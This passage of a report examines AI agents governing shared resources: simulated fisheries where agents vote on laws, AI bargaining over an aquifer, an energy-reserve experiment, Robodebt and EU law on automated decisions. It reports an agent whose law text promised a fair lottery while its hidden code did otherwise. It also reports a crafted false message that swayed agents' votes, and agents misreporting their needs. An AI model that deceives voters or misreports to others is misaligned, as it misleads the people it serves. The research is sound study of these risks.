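Some of this advantage may come from the makeup of the groups rather than from voting. Most of the groups with elections included at least one altruistic candidate, which took very little fish whether or not it won, while the leaderless groups consisted entirely of ordinary voters. A fairer comparison would put the same candidates in both kinds of group and hold elections in only one.

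Elections also did worse than appointing a good leader. In groups of eight honest GPT-4o agents, a permanent leader who cared about the whole group kept the fish stock from collapsing in 90% of runs, compared with 63% for elected leaders. But under a permanent competitive leader, the stock collapsed every time, usually in the first cycle. Competitive candidates often received no votes, so the main benefit of elections seems to be that they let a group avoid or remove a bad leader.

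### Agents that write their own laws

An elected leader in that simulation can only persuade the other agents. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gives the agents binding laws. The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, again has five agents and a lake, and lasts up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

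After fishing, the agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law in the form of a short computer program. A law can limit catches, fine offenders, move resources between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or expel members. It then goes through three steps:

1. A checker runs the law on a copy of the game. It rejects any law that creates resources from nothing or sets a catch limit too low for an agent to survive on. The author gets two chances to fix the problem.
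2. The agents vote. Their ballot shows a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game".
3. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano from OpenAI, Small 4 and Large 3 from Mistral, and Flash and 122B from the Qwen 3.5 family. Several are small versions built to be cheap, and considerably stronger models are now available.

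The simulation has three levels of scarcity. Five agents always need 35 units a round between them, but the lake can yield more or less than that. A run counts as a success if it lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves:

| Level | Most fish the lake can hold | Sustainable yield per round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
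| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under duress, all five agents can survive if they save some of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, fishing alone cannot support all five to the end, though a full lake can still feed four.

Laws seem to help when fish are plentiful, but the evidence is not strong. There were nine more successes in 40 runs with laws than without, a difference that is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for four of the nine, having failed every run without laws and succeeded in four out of five with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

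### A dictator, more thinking or a reserve

Rehm then changed the conditions under fatal scarcity in three ways. In one version, a single agent could enact any valid law without a vote, and the checker rejected any law that would remove this dictator. Six runs succeeded (15%), but there were too few runs to be sure that the dictator helped, and four of the successes came from one model, Qwen 3.5 122B. Dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws than voters did, so a more active dictator might have done better.

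In another version, letting the models reason at length before proposing laws and voting raised the success rate to 27.5%. The agents proposed more expulsions and approved far more laws of every kind. Rehm notes that this result contrasts with several reports, including *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), that stronger reasoning or more capable models can reduce cooperation.

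The last version gave the group a reserve of 100 units at the start. If the agents keep the lake full, it falls short by at most 7 units a round, or 84 over twelve rounds, so the reserve was enough to save everyone. But the agents still had to pass a law to share it out, and 29 of the 40 groups failed, so the success rate was again 27.5%.

All eleven successful groups with extra reasoning succeeded by expelling members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five members. Rehm's measure counts both outcomes as successes because it counts only starvation as failure, even when agents lose their place in the fishery.

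The measure can count a run as a success when most people would not. In the ordinary version, a Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed one of the few expulsion laws that passed, which called for removing four of the five members, including the agent itself. The vote was three to two, with three of the four agents to be removed voting in favor, and the run counted as a success. The law's text described a fair lottery, but its code, which voters did not see, sorted members by how long they had been in the game.

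### Who goes, and when

Rehm blames much of the failure under fatal scarcity on the voting. The agents often proposed laws to expel members, but they passed only two of the 118 whose previews named who would go. Agents who would have to leave voted in favor 6% of the time, and those who would stay did so only 18% of the time.

Some of these refusals were probably sensible. Of the 118 laws, 91 would have removed at least two members, though removing one early enough could have been sufficient. Later in the game the lake was often too depleted to feed even four members, so groups that waited for a crisis may have had no option but to remove more.

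Laws that delayed the expulsion got more support. To find out why, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and had all eight models vote on different versions of it. The law limits everyone's catch when the stock falls below a threshold and expels any agent that cannot get enough to survive. When the threshold was high enough for the law to take effect at once, the preview showed which agent would be expelled, and 8% of votes were in favor. When the threshold was lower, so that no agent would be expelled yet, 55% of votes were in favor.

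This comparison changes both when the agent leaves and whether the ballot names it. In a follow-up, Rehm separated the two:

| When the agent would leave | Does the ballot name it? | Votes in favor when another agent would go | Votes in favor when the voter would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Yes | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Now | No | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| If the stock falls further | Yes | 50.6% | 15.3% |
| If the stock falls further | No | 56.1% | 53.8% |

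Timing made the biggest difference, but it changes a law's substance as well as its presentation. A law that may expel somebody later is milder than one that expels somebody today, because the crisis may never come, so voters had a good reason to prefer it. Agents passed 66 such laws in the full simulations, and only 24 were in runs that later removed a member.

The last two rows are better evidence about the effect of presentation, because the law is the same in both. Adding a true statement about who would have to leave cut voters' support for their own removal from 54% to 15%, but barely changed their support for removing somebody else. The ballots without a name still listed every agent's catch, so a careful voter could have worked out who was at risk, though few seem to have done so.

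The voters had noticed that the law would expel somebody. When the expulsion was conditional, two-thirds of them mentioned it in explaining their vote. When voters were shown the full code instead of the summary, support for both versions fell, but the gap remained wide, at 4% against 35%.

Voting on a rule before anyone knows who will lose by it can be fair. The fishers of Alanya, for example, agree to draw lots for their starting sites while everyone has the same chance of a bad one. The agents in Rehm's test did not have the same chance, because one of them was already catching too little to survive. The ballot included no warning of this danger, so that agent had to discover it for itself.

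### Votes that change with a paragraph

In a separate test, Rehm had the models vote on a law whose only effect was to expel one named agent, and in some cases added a short note to the instructions. Under fatal scarcity, agents with no note accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. Besides appealing to duty, the note praising sacrifice promised agents that the community's survival would reward their sacrifice.

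Other notes made agents less willing to expel someone else. Telling them that the victim would not survive long lowered support by 10 percentage points, while telling them that the rules required a documented offense, public evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28 points. The agents seem to have taken the missing procedure more seriously than the likely death. This is mildly encouraging for designers, because they can write due process into a fishery's rules.

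False information had an even larger effect. In an exploratory test, Rehm used an automated search to find a message that would change the votes of Qwen 3.5 Flash. The message it found was written as an official correction and falsely said that fish were desperately scarce, that the victim had agreed to go and that it would receive support afterward. Votes for the expulsion rose from 3 in 40 to 37 in 40, although the lake had plenty for everyone. The test used one model and a message designed to fool it, but a real fishing company would have much more to gain from looking for such a message.

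### What fishery managers could use

Simulated agents could help find faults in a rule before it applies to people. One of Rehm's groups passed a law to top up the accounts of poor members but left out the step that takes the money from the treasury. The checker approved the law because no member was poor that day. Whenever a member needed help, the software canceled the payment because it would have created resources from nothing.

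The checker missed the mistake because it tested the law only on the lake's current state. The scientists who developed the tuna formula instead tested each candidate over many years of simulated fishing, including bad years. The agents' laws are already programs, so they could be tested the same way. The ballot could then list who would lose in each possible future, which would also help with the problem of the unnamed victim.

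The simulations are much less useful for predicting how people would vote. In most of them, all the agents in a group run on the same model, so they are likely to share the same blind spots. A real fishing town is more varied, with owners and crew, old families and newcomers, and people who remember how a neighbor behaved in the last bad year. None of these studies compared the agents with people playing the same game. Piatti and colleagues suggest adding human players to GovSim, which would better test whether people and agents can keep an agreement with each other. Even then, the agents' votes would be a poor guide to public opinion, because they swing from 2.5% to 91% when the instructions change.

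As in Koster and colleagues' game, the software counts and records everything exactly. It also enforces each law as soon as it passes, whereas a fisheries ministry would need inspectors, patrol boats and courts. Pitt and colleagues' older simulation is more realistic in this respect, because it at least includes a cost for monitoring.

Agents could still draft laws for a real fishery and test them in simulation, leaving the vote to the fishers. Rehm's results suggest that whoever writes the ballot summary would have real power. In the full simulations, the same model wrote the laws, summarized them and voted on them. A fishery could have someone other than the law's proposer write the summary, and let opponents add their own.

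Letting the agents cast the votes would be a much bigger step, because they would then control rule-making, the function that most needs a human check. The agents in Rehm's simulation represent nobody, so no one loses a living when an agent votes for its own expulsion. If an agent cast that vote on behalf of a boat owner, the owner would have to stop fishing, even though the agent might have voted differently if its instructions had included another paragraph.

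## Personal AI agents that bargain over shared resources

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), proposes giving everyone an AI agent that negotiates with other people's agents over pollution, noise, traffic and construction. The agents would learn what their owners care about and settle most conflicts by offering and accepting payments, so no central planner would have to decide who may do what. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

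In one of Krier's examples, a diesel truck's agent plans a route along a street where a child has asthma. The agent for the child's family quotes a high price for driving there, and the truck's agent either pays it or chooses another street. If a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero. Krier would use payments for commercial matters such as delivery routes and equal votes for matters such as the character of a neighborhood. But he also uses payments to decide whether a developer may put up an ugly building, so it is unclear how he would separate the two kinds of matters.

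### Why bargaining might replace planning

The proposal rests partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a planner cannot know what individuals know about their own circumstances, much of which they never put into words. A farmer, for example, knows which field will dry out first and can use that knowledge to decide whether water is worth its price.

Another economist, Ronald Coase, argued that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. If polluting is worth more to the polluter than it costs the neighbor, the polluter can pay to continue. If not, they can agree on less pollution. Transaction costs usually prevent such deals. These are the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. Krier thinks AI agents could do for pennies what now costs $10,000 in legal fees. Communities like those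 Ostrom studied could then make their own arrangements on a much larger scale.

Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency.

### A deal over an aquifer

Suppose four farms pump from one aquifer. Three grow hay, and the fourth is an orchard with shallow wells. In late summer, each hay farm can pump extra water for one more cutting, worth $6,000 to farm A, $8,000 to farm B and $10,000 to farm C. Each extra cutting lowers the water table and adds $1,000 to every hay farm's electricity bill. If even one hay farm pumps the extra water, the orchard's wells run dry and it loses $30,000 of fruit.

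Without an agreement, all three hay farms pump, because each gains far more than it adds to its own bill. The orchard could instead offer each of them $8,000 not to pump, on condition that all three accept. The table compares both outcomes with a season in which nobody pumps and nobody pays:

| Farm | If all three pump | With the deal | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay farm A | $3,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
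| Hay farm B | $5,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 |
| Hay farm C | $7,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Orchard | −$30,000 | −$24,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | −$15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

The hay farms would still not pump if the law protected the orchard's wells. They would have to buy the orchard's permission, which is worth only $15,000 to them, and the orchard would want at least $30,000. As Coase argued, when bargaining is easy, the farms use the water in the same way whoever has the right to it. But the orchard would be $24,000 richer than if the farms had the right.

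Four farmers could work this out among themselves. Agents would be more useful if there were a thousand wells or if the terms had to change with every rainfall.

### A farm that holds out and a farm that lies

The orchard needs all three hay farms to agree, so each farm can try to take most of the orchard's gain. If A and B accept $8,000, farm C can demand $13,000 and the orchard will still gain $1,000. If C misjudges and demands $20,000, the deal fails and everyone pumps.

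Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment it would accept, and software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. Krier argues that members should report their minimums honestly, because inflating one could prevent the deal and would not raise that member's payment.

Whether a farm gains by overstating its minimum depends on how the software sets the price. Because all three farms must agree, the price has to cover the highest minimum. If farms A, B and C enter their true minimums of $3,000, $5,000 and $7,000, the club asks for $7,000 each. If A enters $9,000 instead, the club asks for $9,000 each, the orchard pays $27,000, and A makes an extra $2,000. If A enters $11,000, the total exceeds what the orchard can gain, so the deal fails and A gets only $3,000 from pumping.

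The club could prevent profitable lies by having the orchard name a price before it learns the farms' minimums. An inflated minimum could then block a deal but never improve it. However, the orchard would have to guess what the farms would accept. If it offered $6,000 each, farm C would refuse because its true minimum is higher, and the farms would lose a deal worth $15,000 to them.

Krier would also charge a fee to people who keep naming extreme prices, set as a percentage of the price they name. With a 10% fee, farm A would pay $300 if it named its true minimum of $3,000 and $900 if it named $9,000, so it would still gain $1,400 by lying. The fee would have to be more than a third of the named price to make that lie unprofitable. Even then, farm C could profit by inflating its minimum, since each dollar it adds increases the amount it receives by a dollar until the orchard rejects the deal.

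The fee works better against a farm that blocks deals year after year. Farm C would pay $2,000 a season for insisting on $20,000. But a farm that really needed $20,000, perhaps because its cattle depended on the hay, would pay the same fee.

Krier's strongest remedy is to make anyone who vetoes a deal reimburse the others. If farm C blocked the $8,000 deal, it would owe the other three farms the $14,000 they lost, twice what it earns by pumping. C would have to give in even if its objection was honest, which would leave it little right to refuse. The orchard would also have a new reason to exaggerate its losses, because that would raise the bill for a veto.

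*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, warns that agents competing for a shared resource can misreport how much they need. It suggests systems that certify a claim without revealing the private details behind it. The orchard could prove the depth of its wells this way, but not the lowest payment a farmer would accept, because no instrument can measure that.

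### Rights, wealth and better agents

Krier accepts that agents cannot decide who should have which rights to begin with. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. Some starting point is necessary. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, without property rights, agents that learn as they go may be unable to reach the best joint outcome. But where rights are still in dispute, as with shares of the tuna catch, easier bargaining does not settle the hardest question, which is who should hold them. Paying people not to use a resource can also create new claims to it. For example, a farmer who had never planned a late cutting of hay could plant some just to be paid not to water it.

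Wealth affects the price people will accept. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash and so sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. He suggests equal votes on some questions and public vouchers that would give everyone a basic agent. The vouchers would help poor farmers negotiate for water but not pay for it.

People with a basic agent may also get worse deals than people with an expensive one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees and made 186 deals without consulting them. In parallel trials, the researchers randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

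People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. They were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, but a farmer whose agent sold water too cheaply every week might not notice the bad deals either.

### Absent users and broken promises

Suppose the four farms could sell their water to a nearby city and empty the aquifer in thirty years. Everyone in the deal might gain, but anyone who farmed there afterward would have no water. Krier does not discuss users not yet born. A court could appoint an agent for them, but someone alive today would have to write its instructions and fund it.

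For enforcement, Krier relies on courts, reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the other side keeps its promise. An escrow account could pay the hay farms once their meters showed no late pumping. Somebody would still have to install the meters, check them for tampering and look for unmetered wells.

A government can break its promises more easily than a farm can, because no outside court enforces its contracts. For example, a state could accept the farms' money to leave the aquifer alone, then give the water to a city a year later. Krier, who takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu, replies that public prices would make such a seizure more obvious and that automated audits would make corruption harder to hide. These measures help only if voters or judges can punish the government, and when countries share a fish stock, there may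 be nobody who can.

Researchers have only begun to use AI agents to study this problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a simulation that gives an agent the formal right to seize everything left in a shared pool. According to the paper, earlier simulations did not give any agent that right.

### When cheap bargaining makes things worse

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to greatly reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. They also warn that using an agent can make sense for each person but leave the market as a whole worse off. This can happen when agents create problems for one another, follow their owners' wishes imperfectly, or know less than the other side. For example, job seekers gain by having an agent send many tailored applications, but when all job seekers do this, employers struggle to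 find the right person.

Complaints about a shared resource could multiply in the same way. If each of 100 farms had an agent that filed a claim against every other farm, someone would have to handle 9,900 claims. A farmer in Valencia has to give up a Thursday morning to bring a case, which suggests that the complaint matters. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to restore such barriers deliberately, for instance by charging for each post. They also note that a platform may supply agents that favor the platform, and that the best agents could remain expensive if bargaining well takes a lot of computing power.

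Even if negotiation is free, users have a reason to stay out of an agreement. Suppose ten farms can each pump extra water worth $4,000, and each farm's pumping costs all ten farms $1,000 each. If they all pump, each loses $6,000. If nine agree to stop, the tenth earns $3,000 and the nine lose only $1,000 each. The nine could threaten to start pumping again unless the tenth joins, but carrying out the threat would cost them another $5,000 each.

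*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending they all depend on. It concludes that bargaining agents would not solve the problem, and notes that Coase doubted private bargaining would work among large numbers of people. Companies also cannot easily check how much their rivals automate. A contract to limit pumping would be easier to enforce because farmers can meter a well, but someone would still have to persuade the tenth farmer to sign.

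Agents also need a well-designed marketplace. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas gave each AI agent one good and had it try to obtain another. When 8 to 12 agents bartered in pairs, fewer than half the trades succeeded. Letting them issue IOUs helped little, but an exchange with money raised the success rate to 100%. Krier's agents would have money from the start, but somebody would have to build the exchange. Agents can also have trouble writing contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents negotiating their own contracts did poorly when the parties were in unequal positions, as the orchard and the hay farms are.

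### Four agents and an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use a shared resource when they cannot make deals. Four copies of a language model each managed the electricity of one user, who had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using their own batteries, the four users together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve. The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest.

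The researchers told each agent to keep its own user supplied throughout the run, and warned it that draining the reserve would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. An agent could ask for less, contribute some of its daytime surplus, or switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours of its user's demand. The agents could not talk, trade or see what the others had taken. Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this.

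When the reserve could refill by at least 11 kilowatt-hours a day, the agents kept it at or very near the half-full level. The table shows what happened when it could refill by only 9.17:

| Model | Requests in the first 12 rounds, relative to the fastest refill | Average shortfall below half full | Runs that emptied the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 104% | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 148% | 46% | 9 of 10 |
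| Grok-4.3 | 111% | 58% | 10 of 10 |

The agents could have avoided this by having each user give up only about half a kilowatt-hour a night, which could have allowed the reserve to keep up. Instead, the reserve fell short and users had to buy electricity from the grid, more than 90% of it in the second half of the runs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with two calculated benchmarks. A planner that chose one policy for all four users sustained the reserve. Simulated users who cared only about themselves also sustained it if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they drained the reserve about as badly as Grok did. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the result. The agents behaved as if impatient, but the experiment cannot show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate. Giving them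 more time to reason reduced Gemini's average shortfall to 10% but did not help the other two models.

Krier could fairly reply that these agents had no chance to bargain. An obvious next experiment would let them pay each other to use less. But bargaining might not correct their impatience, because an agent that undervalues next year's water will sell it too cheaply.

### Agents with different owners

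The four agents in each run were copies of one model with the same instructions. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint does not work when agents belong to different organizations, because a company that tells its agents to hold back will lose out to companies that don't. An agent may also overlook sustainability unless its owner makes it an explicit goal, and even then may give it less weight than the owner intended.

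For this reason, Reid and colleagues want the organizations' shared rules to limit use. The system through which the agents draw on the resource would enforce those limits. They suggest testing all the agents together in simulation, charging for use or setting quotas, and automatically slowing or stopping extraction when total use gets too high. They would keep the trigger for these cutoffs secret so that agents could not exploit it. A farmer whose pump stopped during a heat wave would then have trouble finding out whether the system had treated the farm fairly, whereas members of the tuna commission can run the catch formula themselves.

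A public quota would also make bargaining safer. If the aquifer's users first fixed the total they could pump, their agents could trade shares without increasing it. An agent that bargained badly would cost its owner money but would not drain the aquifer. The users would still have to choose the total themselves and decide whether one rich farm could buy everyone else's share.

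## Who answers for an automated public decision

When a program cuts a farmer's water share, somebody has to explain and defend the cut, and be able to undo it. Australia ran an automated scheme without these protections from 2015 to 2019, and it wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. European law now gives people some rights against automated decisions, but its strictest rules for AI probably don't cover programs that allocate water or fish.

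### What a farmer is owed

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to disclose and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, such as bad publicity, fines, or having the forum block or change the decision. The forum does not have to punish anyone, but if it never could, the actor would only be supplying information. Bovens therefore does not count publishing data or consulting people beforehand as accountability.

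The actors in Bovens's account of accountability are people and organizations. A program can keep a record of its calculations, but it cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so a person or an organization has to answer for its decisions.

Suppose a water authority's program cuts a farmer's share from 100,000 cubic meters to 70,000 because a satellite image seems to show 13 hectares of irrigated crops where the farmer's permit allows 10. The rule deducts 10% for each extra hectare. The farmer needs to see the image, the estimate, the rule and the calculation, and to know how to object and by when. The farmer might then be able to show that the extra three hectares are a wet meadow.

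Someone at the authority then has to defend the cut. The software company can explain how the program recognizes crops, but the authority chose the 10% penalty and should justify it.

A body outside the office that cut a farm's water also needs the power to reverse the cut before the crop dies. A court that meets weekly, like Valencia's, would be fast enough. If the program mistook meadows for crops on 200 farms, that body should be able to make the authority correct all 200 cuts, including those affecting farmers who never complained.

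### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, used a simple rule, not AI. The Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints long extracts from the commission's report.

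The law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had records only of what each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other half. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose people can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that:

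| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Supposed overpayment per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights with a job and no benefits | $1,000 | $500 | None |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $500 | $200 |

The rule calculates a debt of $2,600, and a 10% penalty raises it to $2,860, although this person owes nothing. The tax office's total of $13,000 is correct, but the calculation wrongly treats it as if the person had earned it evenly.

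Officials had compared the same records for years, but only to decide whom to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the people concerned and could require employers to give details. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by making people disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

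If someone didn't reply, the system averaged their income automatically. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, and some letters went to old addresses. Some people logged in and confirmed their yearly total with no warning that the system would average it. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

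By then the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

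Once the scheme was running, members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people had little chance of learning about them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated the scheme in 2017. Officials gave the Ombudsman a false account of why the 2014 advice no longer applied, and the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers then cited this report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging, but the government neither acted on the advice nor asked for a final version.

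The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019. By then, two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court, and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", and made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it wanted a clear way to seek review, an explanation in plain language, and access to the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. It also suggested giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

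### Refunds and punishments

The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

A first class action paid out about $112 million in 2022. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a second settlement for $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for it, an average of about $3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost twelve years after the online system's full launch.

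Few officials were punished. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Eight of them had already left, including two former heads of the Department of Human Services, and the commission had no power to punish them. It recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the other four, one of whom retired before being punished.

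The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct. One had misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not have used key admissions they made during the investigation. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal's development as a minister and later became prime minister.

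### What carries over to AI

Robodebt's rule was so simple that a person could refute it with a payslip. A program that has learned its own rule may be wrong about different people in different ways, which makes its mistakes harder to find, and its overseers may be unable to follow how it reaches its decisions. But a water authority could repeat Robodebt's mistake with or without AI. Suppose a farm pumps 1,200 units a year, all outside the four dry months, when the limit is 60 units a month. A program that is given only the yearly total and spreads it evenly will assign 100 units to each dry month and report 160 units of illegal pumping that never happened.

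The incentives would be similar too. If the authority can use software to accuse a farmer for pennies, and the farmer needs a day to answer, it has little reason to check first. It would have a reason if it had to inspect the farm before a cut took effect, or pay for the crops lost through a wrongful one. Tribunal rulings should also lead the authority to review the rule it applied, because Robodebt's victims could win their own cases without stopping the government from using the same calculation on other people.

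### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists these duties as risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by safety law, such as a machine, or because it belongs to one of eight areas listed in an annex. Two of these areas, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, might seem to cover shared resources.

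Critical infrastructure includes the water supply, but only AI used as a "safety component" counts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, clarifies that a component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous.

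The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples, including a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, which it counts as a safety component. None of its infrastructure examples is about dividing water among users. Applying the legal text to several kinds of program gives these results:

| Program | High-risk as critical infrastructure? |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor for drinking water | Yes |
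| AI that controls gates in a water supply, where a failure could flood homes | Probably |
| AI that only calculates each farm's share of irrigation water | Probably not |
| AI that divides a fishing quota among boats | No, because the list does not include fishing |
| A fixed formula written by people, like the one for tuna | No, because the Act does not treat it as AI |

An irrigation share or a fishing quota is more like a business permit than a welfare benefit, and the preamble to the 2026 amendments seems to treat software that assesses permit and license applications as an example of AI outside the high-risk class. A lawyer could argue instead that a water share falls under essential public services, the area that covers welfare benefits.

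The farmer might not get an explanation even if the system is classed as high-risk. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but it excludes critical infrastructure.

The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026 and moved the start date for the eight listed areas from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

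The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the amendments leave intact, covers decisions made by simple rules as well as by AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented to it, but the person can still demand human review, give their side and contest the result. A law can also authorize such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

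In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a water authority probably could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an official sign whatever the program recommends. But Article 22 protects only individuals, so a fishing company could not use it, though a farmer who holds a water permit in their own name could.

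### Whether human approvers catch mistakes

Human review is useful only if the reviewer is able and willing to disagree with the program. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was usually right. Those with the computer missed events when it failed to alert them. They also sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

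Experienced staff can catch some of a program's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child-protection hotline where a fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They could also consider what the caller had told them.

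An official who sees only the program's recommendation has nothing to compare it with. The Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt was in a similar position, although people had written the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the committee's members worked from summaries and usually paid little attention to the attached proposals, of which the social services portfolio alone had 51. They voted on a summary that left out an important part of what they were approving, as did the agents in Rehm's simulated fishery.

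Approvers also need time. An official who has to approve 400 cuts to water shares in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one. That may be enough to notice a missing number, but not to find out whether a green patch is a crop or a meadow.

Counting how often officials overrule a program does not show whether they check it properly, because the program may usually be right. The tuna commission's members have never overruled their formula, but its scientists still check each year for exceptional circumstances. A water authority could test its officials by mixing 20 cuts it knows are wrong into the program's proposals. It would cancel any the officials approved before those cuts took effect. If the officials reject only four of the 20, the authority should not count on them to protect farmers.

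### Letting users fund or halt an agent

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way for the people an AI agent affects to decide together whether it keeps running. In each period, verified people can spend a special currency to support the agent or to oppose it. The agent itself has no currency. If the supporters spend c₁, c₂ and so on, their side's strength is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

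and the same formula applies to the opponents. It favors the side with more people. In the paper's example, five supporters spend 4 units each, which gives them a strength of (5 × 2)², or 100. One opponent spends 36 units, more than the supporters' total of 20, but has a strength of only 36.

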